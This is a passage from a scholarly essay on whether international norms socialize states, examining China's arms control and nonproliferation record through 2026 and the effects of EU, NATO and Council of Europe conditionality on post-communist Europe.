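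Medeiros and Johnston mostly study different commitments, so they can both be partly right. In their joint article, Gill and Medeiros attribute the test ban and the white papers to pressure from many governments, and the restrictions on trade with Iran almost entirely to the United States. Medeiros's and Johnston's accounts compete only over why China's arms control staff grew. Johnston traces the growth to the routines of the Conference on Disarmament, while Medeiros gives American diplomacy some of the credit. Both influences were at work from the 1980s, and it is hard to tell from interviews with the specialists how much each contributed.

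The two accounts imply different Chinese behaviour if relations with Washington deteriorated. Officials who had been persuaded of the value of restraint should still favour it, and a government that cared about developing countries' opinion of it should still avoid nuclear tests. But promises made in return for American incentives should weaken. Medeiros reports that many Chinese officials did regard some of their nonproliferation pledges as political commitments that depended on the overall relationship with the United States. American plans for missile defence, which they saw as a threat to China's security, had made them less willing to support arms control.

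Some early evidence pointed to such weakening, although it concerned military openness more than exports. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Beijing cut off military exchanges with the United States. China had also reported its arms trade to a United Nations register every year since the register began in 1993, but it withheld its reports in 1998 and 1999 because the United States had listed its own exports to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to the value of reporting.

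## China's later conduct as its power grew

By 2010 several incentives that may have influenced China in the 1990s no longer applied. Japan, which had frozen grants over Chinese nuclear tests, made its last new development loans to China in the 2007 fiscal year. Congress stopped holding annual votes on China's access to the American market once China had joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States had offered as a reward took effect in 1998, so China no longer had to earn it. The United States kept some leverage because it could still threaten sanctions, tariffs and, later, controls on advanced chips.

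As China's power grew, commitments it had made only for material rewards should have weakened, and commitments it had made for its reputation should have lasted as long as the audience it wanted to impress still cared. The Chinese government claims that all of them lasted. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office writes that China has ratified or signed more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties and strictly complies with them. This was China's first white paper on the subject since 2005. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes in *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* that it was also the first statement of nuclear policy since outsiders learned how fast China's arsenal was growing.

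### Nuclear testing

China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it. The government sent the treaty to the National People's Congress in 2000, but the Congress has not voted on it. The white paper nevertheless lists it among the treaties China "has joined". The treaty still needs ratification by nine states, according to Daryl Kimball's speech in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). They include the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

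China has meanwhile done some of the work that ratifying the test ban treaty would require. The treaty's organization has certified five radionuclide and seismic stations in China since December 2016, and it certified an infrasound station at Kunming in August 2025. The stations send data to an international network used to detect nuclear tests, including China's own.

The moratorium on nuclear testing is a bigger sacrifice for China than for the United States. China carried out 45 tests before it stopped, and the United States more than a thousand, so American designers have far more data to check their computer models against. If China has kept its promise since July 1996, it has given up test data that its weapons scientists would have liked to have.

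American officials now say China has broken the promise. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). He said China hid its activities by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to resume its own testing.

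Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nor test site. According to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organization, replied that the station had picked up two small events twelve seconds apart and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of a test in the public seismic records for that day.

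The lack of a clear signal proves little either way. The international network can detect explosions down to about 500 tons, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, and a muffled test of the size DiNanno described could fall below that threshold. The United States has since blown up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test would look like (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

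Experts also disagree about what the treaty forbids. Lewis told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may believe it allows very small chain reactions. Kimball says that all five recognized nuclear powers understand it to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. If Lewis is right, Chinese scientists could have run such an experiment in 2020 and thought they were complying. That would resemble China's narrow reading of its missile promises in the 1990s.

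### No first use and a "minimum" arsenal

China itself devised its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, so the pledge serves here only as a baseline for how China treats a norm that no outsider taught it. The government sent the other four recognized nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use in January 1994, and asked them again in July 2024 for a treaty or a joint statement. Only Russia has exchanged such a promise with China, in 1994. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping still called for the prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons, as Taejun Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

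China has given up little by keeping the pledge so far, because no war has tested it. The State Council Information Office also writes that China is improving its early warning and rapid response. A force with both could launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. Such a launch would arguably be consistent with no first use, but it would fit less well with the government's promise to strike "only after being attacked", and if the warning were a false alarm, China would be striking first.

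The size of the arsenal is a harder case for the government. The white paper promises to keep nuclear forces at the "minimum level" that national security requires and gives no number. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected it to disappoint readers who wanted more openness about the arsenal. Outside estimates all point upwards:

- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the stockpile at roughly 410 warheads in 2023, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.
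- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at least 600 in January 2025.
- The Pentagon's latest annual review has the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and passing 1,000 by 2030, as Tang (2026) reports in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*.
- Feng, in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, gives a figure of about 620 for November 2026.

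The Pentagon's projection implies roughly 65 new warheads a year after 2024. The estimators use different methods, so their figures show the direction of the change more reliably than its pace. In August 2026 China publicly showed for the first time that its aircraft could carry out a nuclear strike, according to a China Daily report that Vedomosti's *WSJ* (2026) relays. The United States and Russia still have more than 5,000 warheads each.

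China's promise to keep its nuclear arsenal to a minimum puts no clear limit on the number of warheads, because the government sets the minimum according to its own view of the threat. It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of building a global missile defence called Golden Dome. A planner who expects that system to stop most of China's missiles can call 1,000 warheads a minimum. Gallagher noted that Chinese officials in an earlier period put declarations of intent ahead of numerical limits, and the white paper still says that openness about intentions matters most.

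The growth of the arsenal also raises doubts about whether a norm explains China's earlier restraint. China was poor for most of the time it kept a small force, so it may have built few warheads because it couldn't afford more, not because it thought more were pointless. Its small arsenal in 1995 is therefore weaker evidence of a norm than it seemed then. But lack of money doesn't explain everything, because China could have paid for a larger force well before 2021, when researchers spotted its new missile silos in satellite pictures.

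### Export controls and the arms trade

Export controls are the area in which outsiders taught China most and American rewards mattered most. China's controls have grown in law, though they should have weakened if the rewards had been the only reason for them. China issued missile export regulations in 2002, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, passed a general Export Control Law in 2020 and brought in new rules for dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, in December 2024. It has also helped run four training courses for Asian and Pacific officials on Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Such teaching would be strong evidence of socialization, but four courses are a small sample and the government is reporting on its own conduct.

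China's conduct has been less consistent than its laws. The United States has kept imposing sanctions on Chinese companies for selling missile and drone parts to Iran. Beijing may tolerate these sales, or it may be unable to monitor thousands of small exporters, and it is hard to tell which from the trade alone.

The United States and China have both sought exceptions to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule against supplying states that reject full inspections. The United States, which had helped to create the group after India's nuclear test of 1974, persuaded the members to exempt India in 2008. Two years later China confirmed that it would build two more reactors in Pakistan. It said that an agreement older than its membership covered them, which several members doubted. Since 2016 China has opposed India's entry into the group on the grounds that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation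 Treaty. China is defending the original rule against the United States, which did most to write it, but it is also keeping out a rival after stretching the same rule for a friend.

China has used its export controls in ways that the Americans who taught it about them did not intend. In December 2024 the commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It suspended the ban about a year later. In the white paper, China nevertheless condemns the use of export controls "as a tool for decoupling". Japan had done something similar when it imposed on Korea the kind of unequal treaty that Western powers had imposed on Japan.

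China's accession to the Arms Trade Treaty is a clearer case, because China joined after the United States had withdrawn its support. The treaty requires governments to refuse arms exports when the risk is too great that the buyer will use them for atrocities. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, and the Obama administration signed it that year. In April 2019 Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature. China said that September it would join, and did so in July 2020.

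No sponsor was rewarding China for joining the Arms Trade Treaty, and the most powerful sponsor, the United States, had just left. But joining required little change from China. It already had its own rule against selling arms to buyers without government authorization, and it wanted other states to adopt the same rule because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China's later conduct also weakens the case that it joined out of conviction. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported in 2023 that suppliers in China, including state-owned companies, had sent Myanmar's military about $267 million worth of arms and related goods since the 2021 coup.

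### Talks with Washington

China has never accepted the norm that it should negotiate limits on its nuclear forces with the United States. In the 1980s it wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals first, and it still does. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said that "China will not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage" (Freedom Bunker, *White House Confirms Unprecedented Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral Summit*, 2026, quoting *Arms Control Today*). China's rising power cannot explain this position, because China already held it when it was weak.

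On lesser steps China has been more flexible and less predictable. It suspended arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, much as it had cut off military exchanges in 1999 after the Belgrade bombing. In 2026 American and Chinese officials talked quietly, on the margins of other meetings, about visiting each other's nuclear sites. According to one source in CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, the Chinese raised the idea first. The same report describes China as adamantly refusing to discuss anything that could limit its buildup.

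Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met as a group for the first time at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a channel for crises. Trump told Reuters afterwards that limits on weapons would be very hard to achieve. Feng had argued that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to win concessions on other subjects. Feng's argument fits the 2024 suspension well but fits the offer of site visits less well, since visitors to a laboratory or test site might learn something.

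### When the founder leaves

The United States wrote or sponsored many of the rules that China faced as a newcomer, and has since withdrawn from or refused to accept several of them. Comparing the two countries' records is more informative when the comparison includes what each rule demands of China.

| Agreement | United States | China | What the rule costs China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty | Signed 1996, Senate rejected it 1999, president has threatened new tests | Signed 1996, has not ratified | Data for its weapons designers |
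| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Left 2002 | Never a party | Nothing |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Left 2019 | Never a party | Nothing |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Signed 2013, renounced 2019 | Joined 2020 | Some arms sales, if it applies the treaty strictly |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Never joined | Ratified 1996 | Part of its claims in the South China Sea |

China loudly criticizes the American exits. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government complained of "pragmatism and double standards" in nonproliferation, as *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) notes, and it used almost the same phrase in 2025. But this criticism is poor evidence that China believes in the rules it praises, because the two missile treaties bound only Washington and Moscow. China has a large force of the land-based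 missiles that the second treaty banned, and it declined to join when Trump's officials wanted a wider version.

The test ban allows a better comparison of motives, and concern for reputation explains China's record on it better than strong conviction does. A government convinced that testing is wrong could have ratified the treaty in 2001, regardless of what the US Senate did. Britain and France ratified in 1998 and Russia in 2000, but China has treated the American refusal to ratify as an excuse for its own for a quarter of a century. By signing the treaty, hosting monitoring stations and denying every accusation, China avoids the protests it faced in 1995 and 1996. Few governments will blame it for the delay as long as the United States has not ratified either.

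Explaining China's conduct by advantage is harder to test, because advantage could give China reason to oppose the moratorium or to support it. The moratorium protects the American lead in test data, so China might want it to end. But it also spares China a testing race in which the United States could start sooner, and it holds back India, which has conducted fewer tests than China and has a border dispute with it. Chinese leaders may well accept both arguments, and nobody outside knows which matters more to them.

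An American nuclear test would distinguish these motives better than another thirty years without tests. China's scientists would have much to gain from testing, and most of the blame would fall on Washington. If China still refrained, that would be strong evidence of conviction. Kimball instead expects that one country's test would set off tests by others, and he believes that the White House is still exploring its options. But if China did follow with a test, that would not prove its earlier restraint insincere, because many people who believe in a rule stop following it once others break it.

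Observers also can't tell from conduct alone who made a decision or what they considered. If China skips a nuclear test, the army may have lost an argument, or a laboratory may have found that it could manage with simulations. Interviews like Johnston's would help, but foreign scholars have found Chinese officials harder to interview under Xi. Whether China has actually refrained from testing is also disputed, so observers are guessing at the reasons for restraint that may not have occurred.

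### The South China Sea ruling

In 2016 China rejected an international ruling that applied a norm it had formally accepted but threatened something it valued highly. The Philippines had brought the case in 2013 under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal decided that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which it draws around most of the South China Sea. The tribunal also found that Mischief Reef, where China had a naval post, lay within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. By then China had turned the reef into an artificial island with a runway.

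China had refused to take part in the case, and it declared the award "null and void". It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty and maritime boundaries. The convention doesn't cover sovereignty, and in 2006 China had used its right to exclude disputes over maritime boundaries from compulsory settlement. The tribunal had considered these objections and held that it could decide most of the case without ruling on either question. The Chinese government therefore continued to argue in legal terms but ignored the tribunal that had authority to interpret the law.

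Like China, Nigeria was the stronger party in its dispute, but it gave up Bakassi after losing a comparable case. The United States, by contrast, rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling for Nicaragua and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Great powers have often refused such rulings, so China may have been following the example that founders set. Even if it was, that does not support the idea that China had internalized the law of the sea convention. As its sponsors' leverage shrank, China kept up its declared halt to nuclear tests but defied the South China Sea tribunal. The difference probably depends largely on how much Beijing wanted to do what each norm forbade.

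### Johnston's several orders

Any overall judgment of whether China supports "the international order" would have to average these cases. Johnston argued in *China in a World of Orders* (2019) that the question is poorly framed. American officials and scholars commonly describe China as a revisionist state that challenges a liberal order led by the United States. Johnston objected that they rarely define the order or say what would count as a challenge, and that they tend to equate the order's rules with American interests.

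He prefers to see order as emerging from dealings among many states, organizations and private groups. He distinguishes at least eight orders rather than one, each in a different field, including trade, finance, military affairs, the environment, information and political development. China strongly supports the constitutive order, which contains the basic rules of sovereignty and membership. It gives the least support to the political development order, which promotes liberal democracy, and its support for several others falls in between. The orders can also conflict. When a government insists on non-interference, it both upholds the rules of sovereignty and obstructs the promotion of democracy.

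Johnston's scheme of eight orders explains why China can defend the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reject foreign criticism on human rights without having changed its attitude. It also drops the assumption that a newcomer must be either socialized or rebellious. But eight orders may still be too few, because China's conduct can be inconsistent within a single order. It accepts most of the law of the sea but rejects compulsory dispute settlement when it loses, and in the military order it has stopped declared nuclear tests while enlarging its arsenal. If researchers keep dividing orders until each contains only consistent conduct, the scheme will fit China's record without helping to predict what China does next. Johnston wrote before the new missile silos came to light and before much of the recent American withdrawal, so his assessment of the military order needs redoing.

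### Writing rules for cyberspace

China has tried to write rules for newer fields, where few binding ones existed. Hulvey (2021), in *Developing Order Through Socialization*, examined China's part in a United Nations working group on information technology security, which met from 2019 to 2021 and was open to every member state. She reversed the roles in Johnston's theory of persuasion, treating China as the persuader and other governments as the audience.

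The United States and its allies wanted to apply existing international law to cyberspace and add voluntary norms. China, Russia and others wanted a new binding treaty built on state sovereignty. Hulvey found their preference for a binding treaty surprising because scholars expect authoritarian governments to prefer loose rules. China objected above all to applying humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. Its delegates said this would amount to writing rules for cyber war, which would make such a war seem legitimate. When the Red Cross suggested marking hospitals' computer systems as protected, China's delegates asked whether unmarked systems would then be fair targets.

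They also told the group that a cyber war "can never be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said this of nuclear war in 1985, and China says it promoted the joint statement in which the five nuclear powers repeated it in 2022. China had learned the founders' language well enough to use it against their proposal, and the principle it was defending also came from the founders. The State Council Information Office presents "cyber sovereignty" as a natural extension of the sovereign equality in the UN Charter, which is close to what Acharya calls localization.

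Hulvey coded over 110 hours of speeches, along with written submissions, for whether each government supported a binding treaty. Governments whose General Assembly votes more closely matched China's, her measure of ideology, were more likely to support one. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela repeated China's argument about humanitarian law almost word for word, while Brazil, Mexico, Australia and Estonia argued against it. An early draft of the group's report said that humanitarian law "neither encourages militarization nor legitimizes conflict in any domain". The final report left this out, which Hulvey attributes to China's persuasion.

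Her evidence shows more clearly that governments agreed with China than that China persuaded them. Governments that had voted with China for years may have held these views before its delegates spoke, which would make the result a selection effect. Russia and China had proposed a code of conduct for information security as early as 2011. In her figures, support for humanitarian law depended on how democratic a government was, not on its distance from China. The group also worked by consensus, so a few determined objectors could have removed the passage without changing anyone's mind.

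The victory was also partial. In May 2021, two months after the working group finished, a smaller UN group of experts, including a Chinese member, agreed on a report noting that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict. The campaign for binding rules went further. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime that Russia had first proposed and China had supported. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, China signed, as did Britain and the European Union, which share little of China's ideology, but the United States did not.

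## Comparisons and surveys in Europe

China is one country, and nobody can know how it would have behaved if Washington had offered it nothing. Post-communist Europe comes closer to an experiment, because after 1989 more than twenty governments there faced much the same norms on elections, courts and minorities but different rewards for accepting them. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) admitted the new states at independence, so it could not use membership as a reward. The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights, could refuse entry but had little money. The European Union (EU) could withhold much larger rewards, including access to its single market, subsidies and a vote on its laws. The same government often received only advice about one law and an explicit condition about another.

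EU incentives, however, were strongest in the countries whose histories already favoured democracy, as Levitz and Pop-Eleches point out in *Why No Backsliding?*. A simple comparison of candidates with other states would therefore partly measure a selection effect. Comparing different laws within the same few countries reduces this problem.

### Advice and conditions

Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, compared laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania between 1991 and 1999. Kelley wanted to know whether European organizations could get governments to change these laws through argument, praise and shaming alone, or whether they also had to tie membership to the change. About 700,000 people in Latvia, mostly Russian speakers, became stateless at independence, and as many as 400,000 in Estonia had no citizenship. Hungarians made up nearly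 10 per cent of Slovakia's population and about 8 per cent of Romania's.

She divided the four countries' histories into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 people, including politicians from all sides. She coded each outcome as incompatible, partly compatible or compatible with international standards, and scored opposition among domestic policymakers on a five-point scale. She counted a case as conditionality only if an organization explicitly linked the law to membership, and put cases with vaguer hints in the group for argument alone. This should have made argument alone look more effective than it was.

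The organizations stayed out of 20 cases, and four of those produced a law that was at least partly compatible. They used argument alone in 25 cases and got a fully compatible law in two. They added a membership condition in 19, and almost three-quarters of those laws were fully compatible. The difference was largest where opposition was strong. Kelley's statistical model predicts that, in such cases, argument alone has a 3 per cent chance of producing a compatible law, while argument with a membership condition has a 57 per cent chance.

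Latvia's citizenship law of 1994 shows how a membership condition worked. Parliament was considering a quota that would have let only about 2,000 people naturalize each year. The Council of Europe told a Latvian delegation that the country could not join with the quota in place. Parliament passed the law anyway, but the prime minister, Valdis Birkavs, asked the president to send it back. Within weeks parliament had replaced the quota with a timetable that the European organizations had helped to devise. For several years afterwards the same organizations requested further changes, but Latvia did not make them until 1998, after the EU had linked them to membership.

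Estonia's policy on citizenship for stateless children changed in a similar way. The OSCE had pressed Estonia to grant them citizenship since 1992, without success. The government agreed to discuss an amendment in December 1997, days before EU leaders met to choose which countries to negotiate with, and parliament passed it a year later, soon after a critical EU report. One member of parliament told Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

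Romania, by contrast, was admitted to the Council of Europe without first passing a law on minorities. When the Council invited it to join in 1993, it asked for the law as soon as possible, in keeping with commitments Romania had made. Once Romania was a member, its government offered more promises, then formed a coalition with nationalist parties, dropped the subject and never passed the law. Kelley presents this as a failure of persuasion, but it also shows what can happen when an organization admits a country before it has done what was asked.

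Kelley also looked for signs that politicians had changed their minds. In Slovakia, the nationalists in Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's coalition backed a bill to jail people who organized "subversive" rallies. Parliament approved it twice but rejected it the third time, in February 1997, because some coalition members defected. Only a few months had passed since the second vote, and nobody had done much to persuade them. The bill had also become slightly milder. An EU report on Slovakia's fitness for membership was due that summer, and Kelley concludes that the defectors were responding to the EU.

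Politicians rarely argued that the new laws were right. Guntars Krasts, Latvia's prime minister in 1998, explained that Latvia would not have received a favourable EU report without the changes. Kelley recognizes that such remarks are imperfect evidence, because a politician who privately favours an unpopular law may prefer to blame foreigners for it.

Her study measures laws rather than beliefs, so it cannot show that persuasion failed to change anyone's mind. The organizations also argued for every condition they set. OSCE staff often supplied the content of reforms that the EU had given governments a reason to adopt, and years of argument may have made governments readier to give way. But governments ignored the arguments for years and acted soon after the organizations set a condition, so gradual persuasion is unlikely to have been the main cause of the reforms.

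### Which parties held power

Conditions did not work on every leader. Of the 17 cases that arose under Mečiar or Romania's president, Ion Iliescu, 12 had outcomes incompatible with international standards. Both men had built their support partly on hostility to Hungarians, so compliance threatened their hold on office.

Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues that the prospect of joining the EU and NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in countries that had at first violated liberal norms. Whether it was enough depended on the main parties. Conditionality was effective where all of them were liberal, or where liberal and anti-liberal parties competed. It failed to produce lasting compliance where anti-liberal parties controlled the regime, because a ruler who stays in power by restricting opponents loses more from free elections than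 he gains from membership.

Slovakia had a mixture of such parties. Conditions often failed while Mečiar governed, but his opponents won the 1998 election, brought a Hungarian party into government and quickly met the EU's demands. The EU rewarded the people who replaced Mečiar and gave later governments a reason to keep their reforms, but it did not persuade Mečiar himself.

The reward also had to be large. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz found that EU conditions had strong effects on democracy in neighbouring countries when the EU offered membership, but that offers of partnership and cooperation did not reliably promote it. Schimmelfennig calls the whole process socialization through reinforcement, but under a strict definition of socialization, it is only compliance until someone shows that it continues without the reinforcement.

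### NATO as a teacher

Gheciu (2005), in *Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization?*, gives persuasion a much larger role. She studied NATO in the Czech Republic and Romania, where communist parties had controlled the armed forces and few civilians knew anything about defence. NATO wanted elected civilians to direct the military and wanted parliaments to examine its budgets. She argues that NATO relied heavily on teaching and persuasion, which worked best when both sides accepted who was the teacher and who was the student.

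Both countries also wanted to join NATO. The Wilson Center's *Once In The Club* attributes the Czech Republic's admission to its political and economic progress and to its meeting NATO's criteria, including those on civil-military relations. Officials seeking admission have reason to attend NATO's lessons and repeat what they hear. However, the Czech Republic joined in March 1999, and NATO has no procedure for expelling a member, so Czech officers who kept learning after that date were no longer doing so to gain membership. Romania's enthusiasm during Gheciu's interviews in 1999 and 2000 is harder to interpret because the country did not join until 2004.

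Gheciu and Kelley disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kelley studied language and citizenship laws, which voters felt strongly about and which could win seats for nationalist parties. Gheciu studied defence officials who were learning a technical subject that few voters followed. In Kelley's data, argument alone appears to work mainly where opposition is low, and opposition was lower in defence planning offices than in parliament.

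### Germany and Ukraine

Checkel examined the same kind of contrast in citizenship law, interviewing 85 people about the Council of Europe's norms. The Council wanted states to integrate immigrants sooner, respect minority cultures and tolerate dual citizenship.

German citizenship law, by contrast, was based on descent under a 1913 statute, and immigrants who wanted to become German had to give up their old nationality. Churches, trade unions and immigrant groups campaigned for a change in the 1990s, and one initiative begun in Berlin in 1992 collected more than a million signatures. The campaigners had wanted reform long before they heard of the Council's norms. The leader of a Turkish organization in Berlin was delighted to have more support for his case when Checkel showed him a draft of the Council's new treaty. Chancellor Helmut Kohl still opposed dual citizenship in late 1997.

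The law changed after Kohl lost the 1998 election. Gerhard Schröder's government allowed some dual citizenship in 1999, though only for a limited period. Checkel doubts that persuasion explains the change. A younger generation had taken office, and well-organized employers and rights groups tend to get more liberal immigration laws in any rich democracy. Germany adopted the norm because its leaders changed, and most of the new ones had probably held their views before the Council published its treaty.

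In Ukraine, Checkel found that officials had been persuaded. The country had little experience of making its own policy, because Moscow had made the important decisions. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's office, was a former academic who had studied constitutional law and local government. In June 1993 the foreign ministry set up a commission on joining the Council of Europe under Boris Tarasyuk, who encouraged his staff to look for new ideas. The commission met in private for two years, and the Council's experts argued their case without lecturing. Most interviewees described these dealings as persuasion, not bargaining, and Chaliy gave much the same account in his published articles. The 1996 constitution defined citizenship in civic terms, open to people of any ethnic origin.

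The dates weaken part of this account. Ukraine had given citizenship to almost all residents in 1991, and it passed its law on national minorities in June 1992, a year before Tarasyuk's commission existed. More than a fifth of the population was ethnically Russian, so an exclusive law would have been dangerous whatever the Council advised. Also, the commission's purpose was to get Ukraine into the Council, which admitted it in 1995. Persuasion may still explain how officials came to think about the later laws and why they chose particular provisions, but they had other reasons to be inclusive.

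Power in Ukraine was so centralized that a few officials could change policy after changing their own minds. Checkel does not claim that Chaliy and Tarasyuk persuaded the rest of the country. This centralization also made the norm fragile, because a new president could have replaced those officials in a week. German campaigners had to persuade voters and political parties, which took longer but left many more people to defend the result.

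### What officials in Brussels believe

Laws are poor evidence of belief, so other researchers asked officials directly. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, ought to be an easy place to find socialization because its senior officials usually stay for decades and their job is to serve the Union instead of their own countries.

Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior permanent officials of the Commission in 1996 and again in 2002, and about a hundred answered each time. She asked how far they agreed with statements about the proper powers of the Commission and the member states, to measure their support for supranational norms, which place common institutions above national governments. She then tested whether years in the Commission predicted this support better than an official's background did. Background included experience in a national ministry, loyalty to a national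 party and whether the home country was federal.

"Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization", Liesbet Hooghe's chapter in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, found that support for supranational norms among European Commission officials was fairly high, but had more to do with national background than with service in the Commission. Officials from federal countries such as Belgium or Germany already thought it normal to divide authority between levels of government.

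Hooghe did not follow the same officials from their first day, so she could not observe whether their views changed. Officials who disliked the Commission's mission may have left early, but that would have made long service appear to increase support more than it did, and she still found little effect. A more serious problem is that people who apply to work in Brussels tend to favour European integration already, so their support has little room to grow. Her result is therefore strong evidence that selection matters, but weaker evidence that long service could not change a sceptic's views.

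Jeffrey Lewis studied the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, whose job gives them less reason to favour the Union. They sit on the Committee of Permanent Representatives, or Coreper, which prepares the decisions of national ministers. They meet every week behind closed doors and take instructions from their capitals. Lewis found from interviews that they also follow unwritten rules. They explain their difficulties honestly, avoid isolating a colleague with a real problem at home and try to reach agreement without a vote. Ambassadors who think their instructions are unreasonable will argue with their own ministries for a compromise.

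In Lewis's account, the ambassadors take on a second role without giving up the first. He had earlier studied the 1994 directive that lets EU citizens vote in local elections wherever in the Union they live. The directive made exceptions for Luxembourg, where foreigners were a large share of residents, and for some Belgian communes. Lewis argued that the usual account, in which governments bargain as hard as they can, may not accurately describe how the committee reached agreement.

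Mutual help of this kind is also good strategy, because an ambassador who spares a colleague today can expect the same treatment later. Lewis's evidence therefore does not exclude calculation. It does suggest that a norm can belong to a committee more than to its members, since ambassadors leave after a few years and their successors learn the rules from those who remain. When ten countries joined in 2004, their ambassadors entered a committee with settled habits, and the member states continued to take most decisions without a contested vote.

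The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. Hooghe asked about convictions, and Lewis described conduct in a role.

### After the reward

Once post-communist states joined the EU, they no longer had to earn membership, the largest reward in European politics. Eight joined on 1 May 2004, Bulgaria and Romania in 2007, and Croatia in 2013, so the date of the change is known for each.

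In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) argue that a theory based on incentives predicts that compliance will decline everywhere after accession, and more for democracy than for market rules. Once a state had joined, the EU could only punish it, and the punishments were smaller than exclusion had been. They were also harder to impose for undermining democracy. The Commission can take a state that breaks single market rules to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other members to suspend some of the rights of a state that undermines democracy, but only after all their governments have agreed that the breach is serious and persistent.

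New members' compliance with EU market rules did not decline after they joined. Between 2008 and 2015, most of them broke these rules less often than most old members did, with Poland the main exception. Studies of how states applied EU directives found that eastern governments were no more likely than others to pass laws and then ignore them, contrary to what some scholars had suspected. The new members complied better than the incentive theory predicts, although they still faced the threat of fines, and their officials had spent years building the offices that apply these rules.

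Democracy also held up at first. Levitz and Pop-Eleches compared yearly changes in democracy and governance scores across 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007, allowing for differences in wealth, religion and history. The new members' progress slowed after accession, particularly against corruption, but did not reverse. They still did better than comparable countries outside the Union on political rights, elections and some measures of governance. Only political stability showed signs of worsening, and that result was uncertain.

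They suggest that other influences had replaced the offer of membership. EU funds came with conditions, trade tied the new members to the old, and citizens who had worked or studied in the West expected more of their governments at home. Officials told them about "peer pressure" and the embarrassment of being singled out as a laggard. The data end three years after most of these countries joined, which was too soon to show what a new generation of leaders would do.

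Governments have since relaxed some of the laws that Kelley studied and tightened others. Estonia and Latvia went further than the EU had required on stateless children. Since 2016 Estonia has automatically given citizenship to children born there to stateless parents, and Latvia has done much the same since 2020. Both countries have also moved to end teaching in Russian at state schools, a change that Russia's invasion of Ukraine accelerated. After nationalists returned to government in Slovakia, the country introduced fines in 2009 for some failures to use the Slovak language. Governments thus kept the concession that had become easy to keep, as fewer stateless children were born each year, and tightened the rules where they saw a threat to the nation.

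### Hungary and Poland

Hungary had been one of the most successful candidates for EU membership. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote and, because of the electoral system, two-thirds of the seats, which let it change the constitution alone. It adopted a new one the next year without opposition support. It also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many of the most senior. The Court of Justice ruled against this in 2012, but by then the government had filled most of the important posts. Fidesz later brought much of the media under friendly ownership and forced the Central European University to move its teaching to Vienna.

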